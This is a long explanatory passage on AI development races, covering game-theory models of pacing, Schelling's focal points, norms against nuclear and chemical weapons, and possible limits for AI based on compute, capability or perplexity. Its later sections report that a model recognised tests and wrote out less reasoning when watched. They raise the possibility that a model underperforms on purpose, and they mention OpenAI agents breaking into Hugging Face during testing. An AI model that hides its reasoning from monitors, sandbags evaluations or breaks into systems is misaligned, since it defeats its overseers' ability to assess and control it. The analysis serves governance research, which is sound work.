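The models and the humans played differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. That is much closer to the best play under the payoff table than anything the humans did. GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what humans did next. The human players varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

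Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to their unsafe play.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 per cent of the time. In another test, its choices depended on which of two meaningless letters stood for SAFE. The larger models may have understood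 more. Still, these results are better evidence of how models react to a prompt than of how an AI system would behave if it helped to run a company, and they are poor evidence about human executives.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In the SAFE/UNSAFE game, players can't stop and safety research can't catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, allows both. They were responding to Amodei's call for pacing that September, and asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

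In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment, and each firm's capability grows at its chosen speed. The capability frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. Safety research moves a safety threshold forward at a fixed speed g below 1. If g = 0.5, the threshold advances half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. This rate may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead. If the firms pause when the frontier is already above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up.

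A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so when both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If both instead advance exactly with the safety threshold, each firm's profit grows at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger.

The simplest case has two firms level with each other at the threshold and a constant hazard λ above it. Let r now stand for the rate at which firms discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

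- joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ, the hazard of disaster while racing, exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2 a year, the cutoff is 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing. If r = 0.3, pacing is worth 5, while racing is worth 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05 and 4 at a hazard of 0.15.

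The two firms may not choose the course that is better for both of them. Fudenberg and Koh found two cutoffs for equilibrium. The lower one is the same (1 − g)(α − β), but racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds the higher one, (1 − g)α. The last column of the table assumes α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

| Hazard | Stable patterns | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.10 a year |
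| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.10 to 0.25 a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 0.25 a year |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that drops from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, it gets back (1 − g)β. In the middle region, each firm is therefore willing to pace if its rival does, but not if its rival always races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries pacing against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. When the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make joint racing equally valuable.

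In this model, greater rivalry (a higher β) lowers the first cutoff and doesn't change the second. When one firm's progress mostly takes profit from the other, racing together gains them little, so they can agree to slow down at a lower level of danger. Racing also remains possible, and the region in which either could happen gets wider. By contrast, in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where developers decide once, a greater loss from a rival's success leads to less safety.

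Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also requires the leader to wait, or advance no faster than safety, while the firm behind races to catch up. The two firms then pace together. A leader will accept this only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise it keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and facing danger for too long. Pacing can therefore become impossible if it starts late, even for firms that would have accepted it earlier.

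The grim trigger also works in this model. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α and each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every stage, the threat of endless racing after any departure can keep both firms pacing permanently. At a higher hazard the threat is not believable, because a firm would rather slow down than carry it out, but pacing no longer depends on it.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it strengthens the incentive to wait, in addition to preventing accidents directly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10. A hazard of 0.12, which could have led to either outcome before, now rules out racing as an equilibrium. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves nearly as fast as a racing firm, because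 the danger builds up slowly.

Patience helps only if the hazard rises as the frontier advances, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers that come later in a race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect either cutoff.

### When the rival cannot see inside

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at every moment. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. The rival sees only what the firm has deployed. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

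Below the lower hazard cutoff, no equilibrium sustains joint pacing, whatever the lag. Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is possible however long the lag. Between the two, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.15, secretly racing is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L), where L is the lag in years, and pacing is worth 5, so the longest tolerable lag is about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, it is about four months.

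The parameters are invented, so neither figure is an estimate for real companies. But real companies with only a slight preference for pacing would still need to see each other's work quickly. Fudenberg and Koh infer that a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

This version of the model probably understates the problem, because in it a hidden capability poses no danger until the firm deploys the system. If undeployed systems can cause a disaster, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests, secrecy delays a rival's response and also exposes the rival to a danger it cannot see.

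### More rivals, copying and disputed risks

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. The danger in their model depends on the most capable system, so if there were ten firms, a single one that raced could bring the danger back. The other nine could punish that firm only by racing themselves, which would also hurt everyone who had kept to the arrangement. Some of the nine might prefer to leave the punishing to others.

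Han and colleagues report that their results hold with several teams, although one boundary of the dilemma zone moves. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated populations of up to about a thousand developers and found that the amount of unsafe work depended on who competed with whom. Unsafe work became less common under almost all conditions when a few developers had very many competitors and most had only a few, but it hardly changed when everyone had the same number. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on the few developers with many competitors. That may suit the thousands of companies that build products on AI models, but the leading developers all compete with one another, so each has the same number of competitors, as in the simulations where unsafe work hardly changed.

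Fudenberg and Koh's model also leaves out copying. A cheat in the model keeps its lead because no pursuer can go faster than it does. If rivals could copy its work, its lead would shrink and it would gain less from cheating. But copying would also help firms that had never agreed to pace, since they could use whatever the participants had already built.

Both firms in the model also agree on the hazard and can see where the safety threshold lies. Nobody can do either for real AI systems, and common ways of stating the risk don't help much. For example, the 15 per cent chance of disaster that Roussel and colleagues used is a hazard of about 0.16 a year if spread over one year of racing, but about 0.03 a year if spread over five. With a lower cutoff of 0.1, pacing could last in the first case but not in the second.

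The model's definition of disaster raises a similar problem. It assumes that a disaster destroys all future profit, but OpenAI stayed in business after the Hugging Face incident. A firm that expects to survive most accidents will act as though the hazard were lower than it is.

Two firms may also disagree about the hazard. If one believes it is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.05, the first prefers joint pacing and the second prefers joint racing. The first firm can threaten to resume racing if the second does, but the second would rather both race anyway.

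## Norms of non-use: why nuclear and chemical weapons mostly went unused

Countries at war have more reason to distrust each other than two AI companies do, yet some have kept to limits that nobody negotiated. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them against each other. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In models of repeated games, the threat of a response can sustain restraint, but both sides are assumed to know what counts as a breach. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who can barely communicate come to share that knowledge.

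### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Suppose two people, A and B, will each receive a share of $100 if they separately write down the same way of dividing it. There are 9,999 ways to divide the money to the penny, so random guesses would almost never match. But both are likely to write 50–50, because each expects the other to notice it too. A focal point is a choice that parties converge on without having agreed on it, because it stands out to all of them. It need not be fair. If a notice on the wall read "$80 for A, $20 for B" and each person knew the other had seen it, 80–20 might work just as well.

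Schelling thought the same thing happens in bargaining. A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can stop there, but one who retreats to 49 looks ready to concede more. An army that falls back to a river can make a stand because both sides see the river as a natural place to stop.

He concluded that an unspoken limit in war has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because if it differs only in degree, neither side has a reason to stop there instead of a little past it. "No gas" is such a limit, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind. If five rules seemed equally plausible and each side picked one at random, they would match only one time in five,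 whereas in the assurance game described earlier, a party needs to be more than half sure of its rival before it holds back.

No court enforces a limit of this kind. The two sides keep to it because each expects the other to, and because if they break it they may not find another in time. Keeping to a limit can lead to odd behaviour. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that the United States did not bomb air bases in China during the Korean War, and that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down at North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that the raids would count as starting from Korea.

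Schelling's theory helps identify where enemies might find a limit, but it doesn't show how likely they are to find one. He admitted in 1960 that the restraint in Korea and the absence of gas in the Second World War were more persuasive than anything in his analysis.

### The attempt to make small nuclear weapons ordinary

By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners concluded that these smaller weapons were just another form of artillery. Schelling replied that the variety of sizes and uses made a partial limit harder to find, because there was no natural break between one size and the next. He proposed a thought experiment in which several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize if all their answers match. He predicted that their answers would match only on simple limits,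 such as no use at all. He did not claim that this proved which limits would last.

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) makes the same point with questions. If a state may use ten nuclear weapons, why not eleven? If it may bomb an airfield, why not a bridge? Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book.

The American government had tried hard to remove the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called it false and told colleagues that they must somehow get rid of the taboo. Later that year Eisenhower approved a policy document that described nuclear weapons as "as available for use as other munitions". In 1954 officials discussed using three small atomic bombs to save a besieged French army at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam.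 According to the historian McGeorge Bundy, on whom Schelling relies, Dulles also saw this as a chance to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. In 1955, during a crisis over the island of Quemoy, Eisenhower said that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet". The United States shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan, but China did not invade and the United States did not fire it.

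Schelling thought these statements expressed a wish more than a policy. A government cannot change what other people expect by announcing that they are wrong, the way it can withdraw from a treaty. *Arms and Influence* points out that a government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without a military need, because that might have made them seem ordinary the next time.

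Opponents of nuclear use resisted even apparently harmless exceptions. The neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, did not go into production under President Carter. Critics feared that commanders would find it too easy to use and that it would blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. They made a similar objection to digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. In the 1970s, American arms controllers and energy analysts even dismissed a proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, without argument as far as Thomas Schelling could tell.

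### How the record grew

No one decided to start the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. In 1950 American and South Korean troops were nearly driven into the sea at Pusan, and after China entered the war they faced a long and bloody struggle. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask President Truman not to use the bomb. But Schelling did not recall anyone in the American government giving much weight to the precedent. A norm against using nuclear weapons hardly existed yet, so it was probably not what kept them out of the Korean War.

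By 1964 the record of non-use had itself become a reason not to use nuclear weapons. President Johnson said that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling thought the nuclear states had by then built up an investment in non-use, which any state that used the weapons would destroy for everyone. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on conventional forces that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling called this genuine arms control, though neither side acknowledged it.

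The later cases are more striking because the countries with nuclear weapons would have had little to fear from their immediate opponents if they had used them. President Nixon did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 1973 Egyptian armies crossed the Suez Canal and stood in open desert with no civilians nearby. Schelling (2005) called them perfect targets, but Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, did not authorise a nuclear attack. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine (Goddard and Larkin, *Nuclear Shibboleths*, 2025), but he has not used nuclear weapons.

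Schelling noted that this evidence is limited because the possible target had no nuclear weapons in any of his cases. Fear of retaliation was enough to explain restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the Cold War is little help in judging whether a norm alone would have restrained them.

### Taboo or calculation

Non-use is usually explained by deterrence, an explanation the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called "either wrong or incomplete". She argued that a moral prohibition had developed against nuclear weapons, so that leaders either found using them unthinkable or feared that their publics would. She credits the prohibition partly to anti-nuclear movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*. By her account, many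 of Eisenhower's officials thought atomic weapons could stop the Chinese in Korea, but worries about public reaction at home and abroad held him back.

Rational self-interest could also explain this restraint. Nuclear weapons may have been poorly suited to the military task. A non-nuclear opponent may have a nuclear ally that could retaliate. A state may also fear that using the weapons first would make others readier to use them against it later. Tannenwald acknowledges that this explanation is compatible with a taboo, since a convention against weapons this destructive serves everyone. Self-interest and the taboo are hard to separate in Eisenhower's case, because a calculating leader would take public anger into account, but the public would not be angry unless it already thought nuclear weapons were different from other weapons.

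Goddard and Larkin argue that researchers have lumped together distinct reasons for restraint. The distinction matters because several states are investing in accurate nuclear weapons with low explosive power, and the effect of these weapons on restraint depends on why states have held back so far.

| Reason for holding back | Likely effect of small, accurate nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Retaliation would do unbearable damage | Use becomes more tempting, because each exchange would do less damage |
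| The threat of retaliation is believable | Restraint continues, because a smaller threat is easier to believe |
| Any nuclear use is wrong | Restraint continues, because size is no excuse |
| Nuclear weapons kill too many civilians | Use becomes easier to defend, if the weapons spare civilians |

They add that people reshape norms by arguing about them. A government could cite the duty to spare civilians to justify an accurate nuclear strike, so a strong norm of protecting civilians might help to undo the norm against using nuclear weapons.

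### What the public says

If nuclear use were taboo, people would reject it even when it worked better than conventional weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a survey experiment in which Americans read about a possible strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. The experiment varied how likely conventional and nuclear weapons were to destroy the laboratory, and support for the nuclear option rose sharply as its advantage grew. Those who still opposed it mostly gave a practical reason rather than expressing moral revulsion. They feared that other states would follow the example and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, a concern close to Schelling's own argument for the tradition of non-use.

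Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, moved the American choice of 1945 to an imaginary war with Iran. Three nationally representative groups read mock news articles in which the United States could either invade, probably losing 20,000 soldiers, or try to end the war with an air strike on civilians. In one version the strike was conventional and killed 100,000 Iranians, in another it was nuclear and killed the same number, and in the third it was nuclear and killed two million. According to War on the Rocks, respondents preferred the invasion only when the strike would kill two million. But about 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered even that strike, which would kill 100 Iranian civilians for every American soldier saved.

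The difference between the two answers suggests that many people would support a decision they would not have made themselves, perhaps out of loyalty to a president at war. So the results are weak evidence that Americans want to use nuclear weapons, but much better evidence that public opinion would not stop a president who wanted to.

Later studies have had mixed results. Follow-up surveys by Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found similar attitudes in France, Britain and Israel, with support falling as civilian deaths rose. However, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with questions about ethics and international law, and found that norms against attacking civilians did restrain people. Goddard and Larkin's review of these studies also cites several in which support dropped once people learned about the drawbacks of nuclear use. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*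 (2026), which reports a series of experiments with the Iran scenario since 2019, concludes that people share no general attitude to nuclear weapons in war and that their views depend heavily on context and on the individual.

Schwartz (2024), writing in Lawfare, reported that people surveyed in the United States and India did not judge foreign nuclear use more harshly than their own country's, contrary to the assumption in NSC 68, an American policy paper of 1950. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even when an allied or partner country carried it out. The surveys share a limitation with the historical cases, because none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

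Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the earlier experiments used invented scenarios without real political stakes. The public also does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) observed that almost nobody in Washington seriously proposed using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, although some policymakers had considered preventive nuclear war a good option fifty years earlier. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War wargames, which show that officials worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. The norm may therefore be stronger among decision-makers than among survey respondents, which would make it depend on who is in office.

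### Chemical weapons and what a breach does

Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned its use but let states keep stocks, and many signatories reserved the right to reply in kind. Nearly all the European belligerents of the Second World War had signed it. *Arms and Influence* argues that their restraint depended both on the treaty, which gave them a ready-made rule, and on the threat of retaliation, which led each side to keep to it.

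Events elsewhere support the view that restraint protected those who could retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas against Chinese forces, who could not retaliate in kind. Nazi Germany murdered prisoners with poison gas in its extermination camps but did not use it on the battlefield.

Iraq broke the norm openly in the 1980s, when it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks, but the Security Council imposed no penalty, and Iraq continued. In March 1988 its forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of people. Yet Iraq did not use chemical weapons in 1991 against the American-led coalition, which could have retaliated with far more destructive weapons. A chemical attack on the coalition might have led to the use of nuclear weapons too. Schelling was confident that if a devastating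 gas attack had made the president want to escalate beyond conventional weapons, American commanders would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons, because they had trained with those and despised poison.

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than a thousand. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Its forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and repeatedly dropped chlorine, which has too many peaceful uses for a treaty to ban possessing it. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, other sites in 2018.

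In 1960 Schelling warned that the first use of a nuclear weapon in a limited war might destroy the main inhibition against using them. By 2005 he was less sure, and thought the horror might strengthen the inhibition instead. The record of chemical weapons falls between these two outcomes. Iraq kept using them after a weak response, and Syria kept using them after a stronger one. But most states did not copy them, and the treaty against possession came after Iraq's attacks. Syria also denied using chemical weapons, which suggests that it still expected to face consequences for admitting it.

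This is encouraging, but gas may be an easy case. Masks and protective suits greatly reduce its effect on a modern army, so most armies lose little by giving it up. If a weapon decided a war, more armies would probably adopt it.

### Restraint in use without restraint in building

Nuclear arsenals grew while the tradition of non-use strengthened. In her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald describes the development of larger and deadlier arsenals through most of the Cold War. Goddard and Larkin put the combined American and Soviet arsenal at over 30,000 strategic (long-range) weapons, not counting shorter-range battlefield weapons. Neither country fired any of these weapons at an enemy.

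The norm against using nuclear weapons did not fail when states built them, because it never forbade building. A state can hold a nuclear weapon in reserve to make others hesitate to attack. Schelling said that for sixty years the effective use of these weapons had been for influence. States gave up little by not using them and benefited from building them even if they never went off.

Efforts to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons have been separate from the norm against using them, with their own treaties and inspections. Schelling thought these efforts had succeeded better than most experts expected. So states can also show restraint in building weapons, but the nuclear powers' record of non-use is no evidence that they will.

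Possessing such weapons is dangerous even when the norm of non-use holds and nobody intends to use them. The United States took until 1961 to learn that nuclear warheads need exceptionally secure protection against accident, theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. Testing also did direct harm. In 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

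### Which AI dangers such a norm could reach

A norm of non-use works on someone who has a capability, decides whether to use it against an enemy, and expects the enemy to notice. An AI-driven attack by one state on another's power grid fits this description fairly well, since a government would have to order it, the damage would be obvious, and the victim could retaliate. But hostile acts on computer networks range from spying to sabotage in small steps, much like the nuclear weapon sizes Schelling considered, and the victim may not know who was responsible, which would prevent it from retaliating in kind.

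The pattern of non-use applies less well to biological attack. States have long condemned such attacks, but part of the worry about AI is that it would help people who don't care what states condemn. Schelling hoped that even terrorists with a nuclear bomb would prefer to keep it as a threat, but a small group that wanted mass death would have no reason to hold its weapon back.

Restraint is also harder with AI because a company earns money from a model by running it, whereas a state can deter attacks with nuclear weapons it never uses. The same model can find a software flaw for an engineer who wants to repair it or for an attacker who wants to exploit it. A norm would therefore have to forbid some purposes and allow others, and outsiders would find violations harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. Chlorine posed the same difficulty in Syria because it is a common industrial chemical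 that is banned only as a weapon.

A promise not to use AI as a weapon would also leave in place the dangers that don't involve a decision to attack anyone. Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. A system that escaped control during training could also do harm without anyone ordering it, before its developer had finished it. A state that never used its system might still alarm a rival that feared a first strike.

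In recursive self-improvement, using a system and building the next one are the same activity. A company could still promise not to use a new model for research on its successor, as Anthropic partly did with its 14-day wait. But that use happens inside the company, can grow gradually, and is invisible to rivals until the successor is ready. A limit on it would have to cover development itself, and rivals would need a way to recognise that development before the successor was finished.

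## Choosing a limit for AI that every rival can recognise

AI development has no obvious stopping place like the line between gas and no gas. Models improve by small steps, so anyone who wants to limit them has to draw a line somewhere on a continuous scale and get rivals to accept it. A usable limit has to pass four tests:

- Rivals can see whether a developer has crossed it, soon enough to respond.
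- A developer has little room to reinterpret it once it becomes inconvenient.
- It lies short of the danger, so that a developer who reaches it can still stop safely.
- It marks the same amount of danger after methods have improved.

It is hard to set a limit that is both easy for rivals to agree on and relevant to the danger. Rivals can easily agree on a count of chips or days, but the count may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. A description of the danger itself is more relevant, but applying it takes judgement, and the person judging usually works for the developer.

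### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models above 10^26 FLOP. Both laws allow developers to cross these thresholds but then impose duties, such as assessing the model's risks or publishing a safety plan. Rivals could adopt either number as a limit they will not exceed.

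A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta trained the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the Californian one. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer could run 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months at 40 per cent of their top speed.

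Training compute is attractive as a limit because it can be calculated before training starts. The developer doesn't have to build a dangerous model to find out that it has exceeded the limit. A run that large also needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide, although outsiders can't easily tell what the chips inside are doing.

Nothing special happens to a model when its training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP. By Schelling's reasoning about focal points, a developer therefore has no reason to stop there instead of at 2 × 10^26. But a number already written into law might stand out enough for rivals to settle on it. Unfortunately, the EU and California have written different numbers into their laws.

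The larger problem is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If the compute needed for a given ability halved annually, a developer that stayed at 10^26 FLOP for three years could end up with a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Lawmakers could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but each change would reopen the bargaining and make the limit a less obvious place to stop.

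Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when people use it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can often solve harder problems if its user pays for more steps. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier 2025 model, GPT-4.5, because it used a smaller model and did more training after the initial phase. If that estimate is right, a cap at the level of GPT-4.5 would have allowed the more capable GPT-5.

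### Dangerous capabilities

Companies' own safety frameworks describe the dangerous abilities directly. The areas covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework include cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

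OpenAI tests its models against this definition during development. In August 2026, Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rules covered isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights.

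After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. The company released Astra two days after the announcement, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. It also restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

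The threshold therefore set conditions for going ahead. OpenAI built the model, found it dangerous, added protections and released it. That may be reasonable if the protections are good enough, but a rival who expected OpenAI to stop at Critical would have been mistaken.

The definition also leaves room for judgement. It refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and to work "without human intervention", whereas the September finding refers to previously unknown flaws in general, found "without a person guiding each step", provided the model has the right tools and access. OpenAI was probably paraphrasing the definition, and in this case a looser reading would have led to more caution. But a company that wanted to release a model quickly could use the same freedom to read the definition more strictly.

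Timing is another weakness, because a company can test an ability only once some version of the model has it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind, although Astra was not involved. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that earlier company frameworks had concentrated on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe enough, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. This moves the decision earlier, but the decision then depends on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

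The tests are becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose. Rodriguez gives no evidence that Astra did, but the possibility makes a result below a threshold less informative than one above it, because a model that fails to break into a hardened system in a test may still be able to do so.

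Capability thresholds keep their meaning better than compute thresholds as methods change, because a model that can find unknown flaws in hardened systems is dangerous however it learned to do so. But if defenders use AI to repair their software, the standard for a "hardened" system will rise, and a model will need more skill to reach the same threshold.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. An evaluator runs the model on text it was not trained on and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss, and e raised to that power is the perplexity. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, −ln p is 0.69 and 1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the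 model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers base shared limits partly on this measure. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and that later stages mostly bring out abilities already there. If so, progress in pretraining should be informative even after today's tests of particular skills become too easy.

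The essay gives scores for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The middle column of the table converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Implied probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
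| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 (recent models) | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model through its written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit. He thinks this is urgent because AI could begin to produce major advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics, and safety research would probably not keep up.

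*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. His figures make 0.70 an obvious candidate, since it is a round number just before the range where he expects new abilities. But that 0.70 would be measured on OpenAI's private code, which most other developers cannot use.

Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing companies among the weaknesses of his proposal. Companies train and test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9. The first has the lower average loss per token, but its total loss is 240 against 225, so the second predicted the file better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes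 this distortion, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested reporting scores that way. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could publish a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

The measure also misses progress made after pretraining, which Pachocki admits too. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although reasoning models appeared in between. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years. GPT-5 exposed the same weakness in compute thresholds, although perplexity reflects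 better pretraining algorithms, which a compute count misses.

Two more of the weaknesses Pachocki lists concern where to set the limit. The first is that nobody cares about predicting text for its own sake, so a score does not correspond to any particular danger. He says it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities in his table would appear at those scores. The second is that some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so there is a minimum loss that no model can beat, and nobody knows what it is. If the minimum were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. Equal steps in the score would then represent larger and larger improvements in the model, so a limit that looked far off might be very close.

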